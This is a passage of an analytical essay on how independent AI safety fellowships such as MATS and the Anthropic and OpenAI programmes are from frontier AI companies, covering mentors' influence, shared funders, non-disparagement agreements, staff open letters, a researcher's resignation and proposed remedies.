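A Google DeepMind employee had given a fuller defense in an earlier debate about MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, arguing that whoever builds the most advanced AI will need an excellent safety team, that some research requires direct access to frontier models, and that junior researchers probably learn technical skills faster among a company's experienced staff. The employee admitted to being biased and defended only joining safety teams, agreeing that it would be bad if fellows joined capabilities teams. The employee also considered government institutes and nonprofits solid options for people who work on evaluations.

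The argument about access applies only to fellows who need a company's internal models or training records for their research. The argument about learning partly supports the critics, because newcomers who learn quickly from company colleagues probably absorb their opinions quickly too.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post advising engineers on whether to join a frontier developer, also objects to working at these companies. Its author credits them with a large share of the world's interpretability research, but expects them to use any safety result that helps make AI more powerful, since they put far more effort into that goal. The author also doubts that one more safety researcher would change much. Safety staff probably do change what a company does, as defenders assume, but the company probably changes them too, as critics assume. The number of fellows each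 company hires can't show which effect is larger.

The evidence that insiders understate the risks is mixed. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over the danger from AI. According to the summary, the company's alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that Anthropic has no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems. A team under strong pressure to sound reassuring would be unlikely to say that in public. But a team's leader has more freedom to speak than a new hire, and it is easier to say that AI is dangerous than to criticize a recent decision by one's employer.

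Having a company mentor doesn't always lead to a company job. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Marius Hobbhahn at MATS, and Hobbhahn went on to work at Apollo Research.

### Whether the nonprofits are independent

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that nonprofit status does not make an organization that evaluates AI models independent. People who want fellows to work outside the companies often assume that nonprofits are independent. He traced the funding and staff of the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which has set out conditions for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organization, for example, had previously worked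 for OpenAI, an academic center and a philanthropic funder. He asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

Bak-Coleman has his own stance on AI risk, dismissing warnings that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". He also used AI extensively to compile his diagram of the connections and asks readers to report errors. Shared funders and former employers show that influence is possible, but not that any particular evaluation was biased. His main point, though, is about trust, and he bases it on a standard from METR, one of the evaluators. Under its policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all of the staff's conflicts of interest would trust an assessment materially less.

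The fellowships have the same connections. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, MATS's main funder. Before interviewing Ryan Kidd, the host of The Cognitive Revolution told listeners that he had donated to MATS and that MATS sponsored the show, and he joked about a circular flow of funds. Disclosures like this at least let an audience discount the praise. These connections also suggest that a placement record that divides fellows into "companies" and "elsewhere" would make the second group look more independent than it is.

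### What a fellow risks by disagreeing

A fellow who hopes for a job has a reason not to offend the company that might offer one, and Anthropic hires over a third of its fellows. The mentor's reference may matter even more. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a former fellow who had no doctorate, formal research experience or first-author papers at leading conferences advises others to work on their project instead of job applications, because a good reference from the mentor helps far more. This is sensible advice for someone in that position, but it also means that one person's opinion can determine where a fellow goes next.

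*My MATS Summer 2023 experience* is by a machine learning engineer who quit a job to join Ethan Perez's stream and stayed for about nine months, until the project's paper was ready to submit. The engineer recommends the program and, somewhat unexpectedly, most valued the soft skills, which a MATS coach helped with. Neither of these fellows complains of pressure from a mentor. However, the fellows who write such accounts are mostly satisfied ones, and many still work in the same small field. Accounts by fellows who turned down a company's offer, or who criticized the company afterwards, are hard to find. This could mean that fellows have little to complain about or that complaining is risky.

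In a 2025 forum debate, one defender of company safety researchers said they did not expect junior people who want a job to stand up to a more experienced mentor. This admission is useful because defenders have less reason than critics to make it.

Employees describe subtler pressures. An Anthropic shareholder commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) denied that the shares' value had much influence on their judgment, and was more concerned about having a stable, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and enjoying being in the know. A fellow working among researchers they admire may feel most of these pressures without owning any shares. Carlsmith mentions in the essay that he showed it to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. That is ordinary courtesy from a new employee,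 but someone less established might well soften a draft before showing it to them.

Legal agreements can also keep people quiet. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had made employees sign strict non-disparagement agreements, which restrict criticism of the company. The critic from the founders debate, or someone with very similar views, has said that Anthropic also had people sign agreements restricting what they can say, although the company has said it does not plan to enforce them. Both reports cover people who worked for or closely with the companies, and neither shows what fellows sign.

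### Safety research that also helps the company

In August 2025, an Anthropic employee encouraged forum readers to apply to the company's fellowship and said that it was probably, alongside MATS, the main recruiting pipeline for safety roles there. The employee was trying to attract applicants and so had a reason to emphasize job prospects, but the statement is still unusually direct for an insider.

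A reader replied that two of the six papers from the latest round were not mainly about safety. One found that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The other introduced a way to train models on tasks without supplied answers, by rewarding answers that are consistent with one another. The second paper included a test of whether the method made models more truthful, but the reader pointed out that the benchmark mostly measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model can also be perfectly consistent and have bad goals. The reader was concerned that fellows might join to work on safety and then have to decide whether to refuse a project.

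Defenders gave several replies:

- Research often ends up somewhere other than planned, and the work on longer reasoning grew out of a safety project that had started at a nonprofit.
- Training without correct answers could help people supervise models on problems too hard for humans to grade.
- Companies invest about 30 times as much in capabilities as in safety, by one defender's estimate, so a few papers that help with both make little difference.

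The last reply is the weakest because, although it may be right about the overall risk from AI, it doesn't address whether fellows should know in advance what kind of work they will be doing. A former MATS fellow also remembered several projects there that were purely capabilities research, though a smaller share than at Anthropic, so having an independent host evidently doesn't prevent such projects.

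The two sides then argued about motives. One compared safety researchers at an AI developer with scientists at a tobacco company, who can convince themselves that work in their employer's interest is also good science. The other replied that many of the supervisors had worried about AI for years before they joined a company. It also argued that if the supervisors had been passing off commercial research as safety research, some sincere colleague would have resigned and said so, and that nobody at Anthropic had.

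Coxon resigned a year later, but he did not make that accusation. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in the future. His resignation provides little support for the tobacco comparison. But he had been there for only four months, and people can adapt their research to an employer's interests without noticing, in which case they would have nothing to expose.

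This problem put off at least one potential applicant, who strongly wanted to do work that others would respect but was leaning towards the view that all their own ideas for short-term safety research would do more harm than good. The companies and MATS survey only those who took part, so they can't learn much from their surveys about people who were put off.

### Whether fellows still worry about catastrophe

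The critic from the founders debate also claimed that half of MATS fellows can no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS's leadership rejected this, but a researcher who attended in both 2023 and 2025 called it "sadly somewhat true" after meeting people in the 2025 cohort who had apparently never considered the question.

The rest of this researcher's account is less damning. Most fellows in 2025 were very concerned about the risk, and a significant minority said in an informal poll that they had ordered a new book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Fellows who were strongly convinced of the danger were the exception in 2023 too. The 2023 cohort had more people who impressed the researcher, but also more who were very incompetent. One person's memories of two cohorts are not strong evidence of a decline.

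MATS pointed to its acceptance rate, which fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and to better coding scores and mentor ratings. These figures show that fellows are technically stronger, which the critics had mostly conceded, but they don't measure what fellows care about. A more prestigious program also attracts more people who mainly want a well-paid job in AI, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many of them got in.

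MATS agreed that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out experiments and that fellows spend less time on the larger arguments, but it considers this good. Another commenter argued that someone can build excellent research tools without expecting a catastrophe. That is true during the program, when a mentor chooses the work. The critics worry more about the following year, when a former fellow with no strong view about the risk may take the best job available, possibly on a capabilities team.

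The researcher who attended twice suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on questions such as why a trained system might seek power. Applicants could easily prepare for the test, so it would measure knowledge better than concern. It might still be worth having, because someone who knows the argument can better judge a mentor's project.

### The launch of OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI announced its fellowship on April 6, 2026, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into the company. The investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes the timing and questions whether outside fellows can replace safety research within the company.

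OpenAI created its superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of its computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised resources. OpenAI also dissolved a team working on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026. When the *New Yorker* reporters asked to speak to people working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied that this was not "a thing".

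A company can't design a fellowship in a few hours, so the investigation did not cause OpenAI to create one. But the reporters had already contacted the company, so it could have chosen when to announce the fellowship. At most, the timing suggests that OpenAI wanted some good news that day.

The charge that the fellowship replaces internal safety work is more important and harder to assess. OpenAI still had people in safety roles that summer, including a head of safety and researchers on alignment and monitoring, and its staff mentor fellows at MATS. Job titles don't show how many people, how much computing power or how much authority these teams have. Fellows could not do the same work in any case, because without internal access they can't inspect a model during training or take part in decisions about releasing it. If OpenAI has reduced its internal safety work, the fellowship may improve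 the company's reputation but does not make up for the reduction. Outsiders could check for such a reduction if OpenAI published annual figures for its internal safety staff and computing power alongside the fellowship's budget.

### Speaking in a group and speaking alone

The best-known evidence that AI company staff speak up is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 28, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324.

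So many signatures are strong evidence that company staff sometimes discuss the dangers in public. Several people who supervise fellows signed, including Perez, Hubinger and Neel Nanda. Alex Cloud, who had worked on subliminal learning as an Anthropic fellow and had since become an employee, also signed.

But signing carried little risk. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed too, and OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In addition, the request was addressed to the government, and any slowdown the government organized would presumably affect competitors too. Even so, 267 signers, almost a quarter of the total, stayed anonymous. Some may have been avoiding attention from the public rather than from their employer.

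A letter about military contracts is better evidence of independence. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for military contracts at the time, so the signatories were asking their employers to risk losing business.

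A junior fellow who criticizes a company alone is more vulnerable than an employee who signs a group letter. A company can't withhold references from a thousand people without causing a scandal, but a mentor can write one lukewarm reference without anyone noticing. A fellow's placement also ends within months, while an employee still has a job after signing. The July statement was for employees, so current fellows would not normally have been able to sign it.

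Coxon signed the July statement with hundreds of colleagues and kept his job. In September he spoke out alone by resigning, two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. His announcement drew more than 115 million views, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gave him more financial security than most fellows have.

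### Remedies

Programs have tried several ways of making fellows less dependent on one company, and each affects only some of the channels of influence.

| Remedy | Channel it addresses | What it leaves largely unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A second mentor from another organization | Supervision and references | The choice of problem, if company staff pitch it |
| Choosing a topic before a mentor | The choice of problem | References and job prospects |
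| Computing budgets from an independent host | Control over experiments | Access to internal models |
| A funded extension that does not depend on the mentor | Pressure to accept the first job offer | The mentor's earlier influence on taste |
| A placement run by a government | Pay, supervision and job prospects | Access to internal models, unless companies agree to it |

Mixed mentoring is probably the easiest option to expand. The Anthropic employee who promoted the fellowship in 2025 mentioned that some of its mentors, such as Owain Evans, work elsewhere, which few applicants knew. A second mentor can disagree with the first and write an independent reference, but only if they know the project well.

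Letting fellows choose a topic first works best for people who already know a subject. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a former Pivotal fellow with a legal background describes using the weeks before the program to settle on a direction with a research manager and consider who might be a good mentor. The topic was the legal liability of AI developers, which a company's own staff would be unlikely to propose. A software engineer who is new to safety might find the choice much harder.

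PIBBSS, another AI safety fellowship, went further in 2023 and let some fellows pursue their own direction with support from the organizers. According to its *Retrospective*, the organizers did this only when they liked the idea and had good evidence that the fellow could work independently. They thought it worked well and helped with the shortage of mentors. However, fellows still had to persuade the organizers that their ideas were promising.

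Fellows may also need permission to produce less. One MATS mentor found most projects at a recent poster session shallow, and blamed a system in which visible results help careers even when mentors would prefer careful thought. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking, producing only a few blog posts, and had now chosen fellows who would be happy to do the same. This approach addresses the pressure to pick quick experiments, but a fellow without a paper has less to show the next employer.

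MATS tries to protect variety by supporting many approaches. Kidd compares it to an index fund, which buys a little of everything. The researcher who attended twice suggested putting one strong researcher in charge instead, but admitted this could backfire. A single director would give the program a clearer purpose, though fellows would depend on the director's taste as well as their mentor's.

MATS found that mentors were less involved in its 2024 extension than in the main program, and that its own research managers were more helpful. It also expected more independence from fellows. That makes the extension a good time for fellows to develop their own questions. MATS would have to drop the mentor's endorsement and rely on its blind review alone to remove the mentor's influence over who gets an extension, which might make the decisions fairer but less accurate.

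Independent compute does not give anyone access to a company's internal models. The AI Evaluator Forum wants to place outsiders inside companies as embedded evaluators, who could have that access without being employees. They would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Bak-Coleman objects that the people likely to fill these positions are too close to the industry.

A government could run a similar placement for junior researchers and pay them itself. Part of this arrangement already exists, since staff of the UK's AI Security Institute mentor at MATS. Fellows would have a public employee as a referee and a possible career outside the companies. Governments would need to offer enough permanent jobs to make that career realistic, because fellows who expect to apply to AI developers the next year would still have a reason not to offend them.
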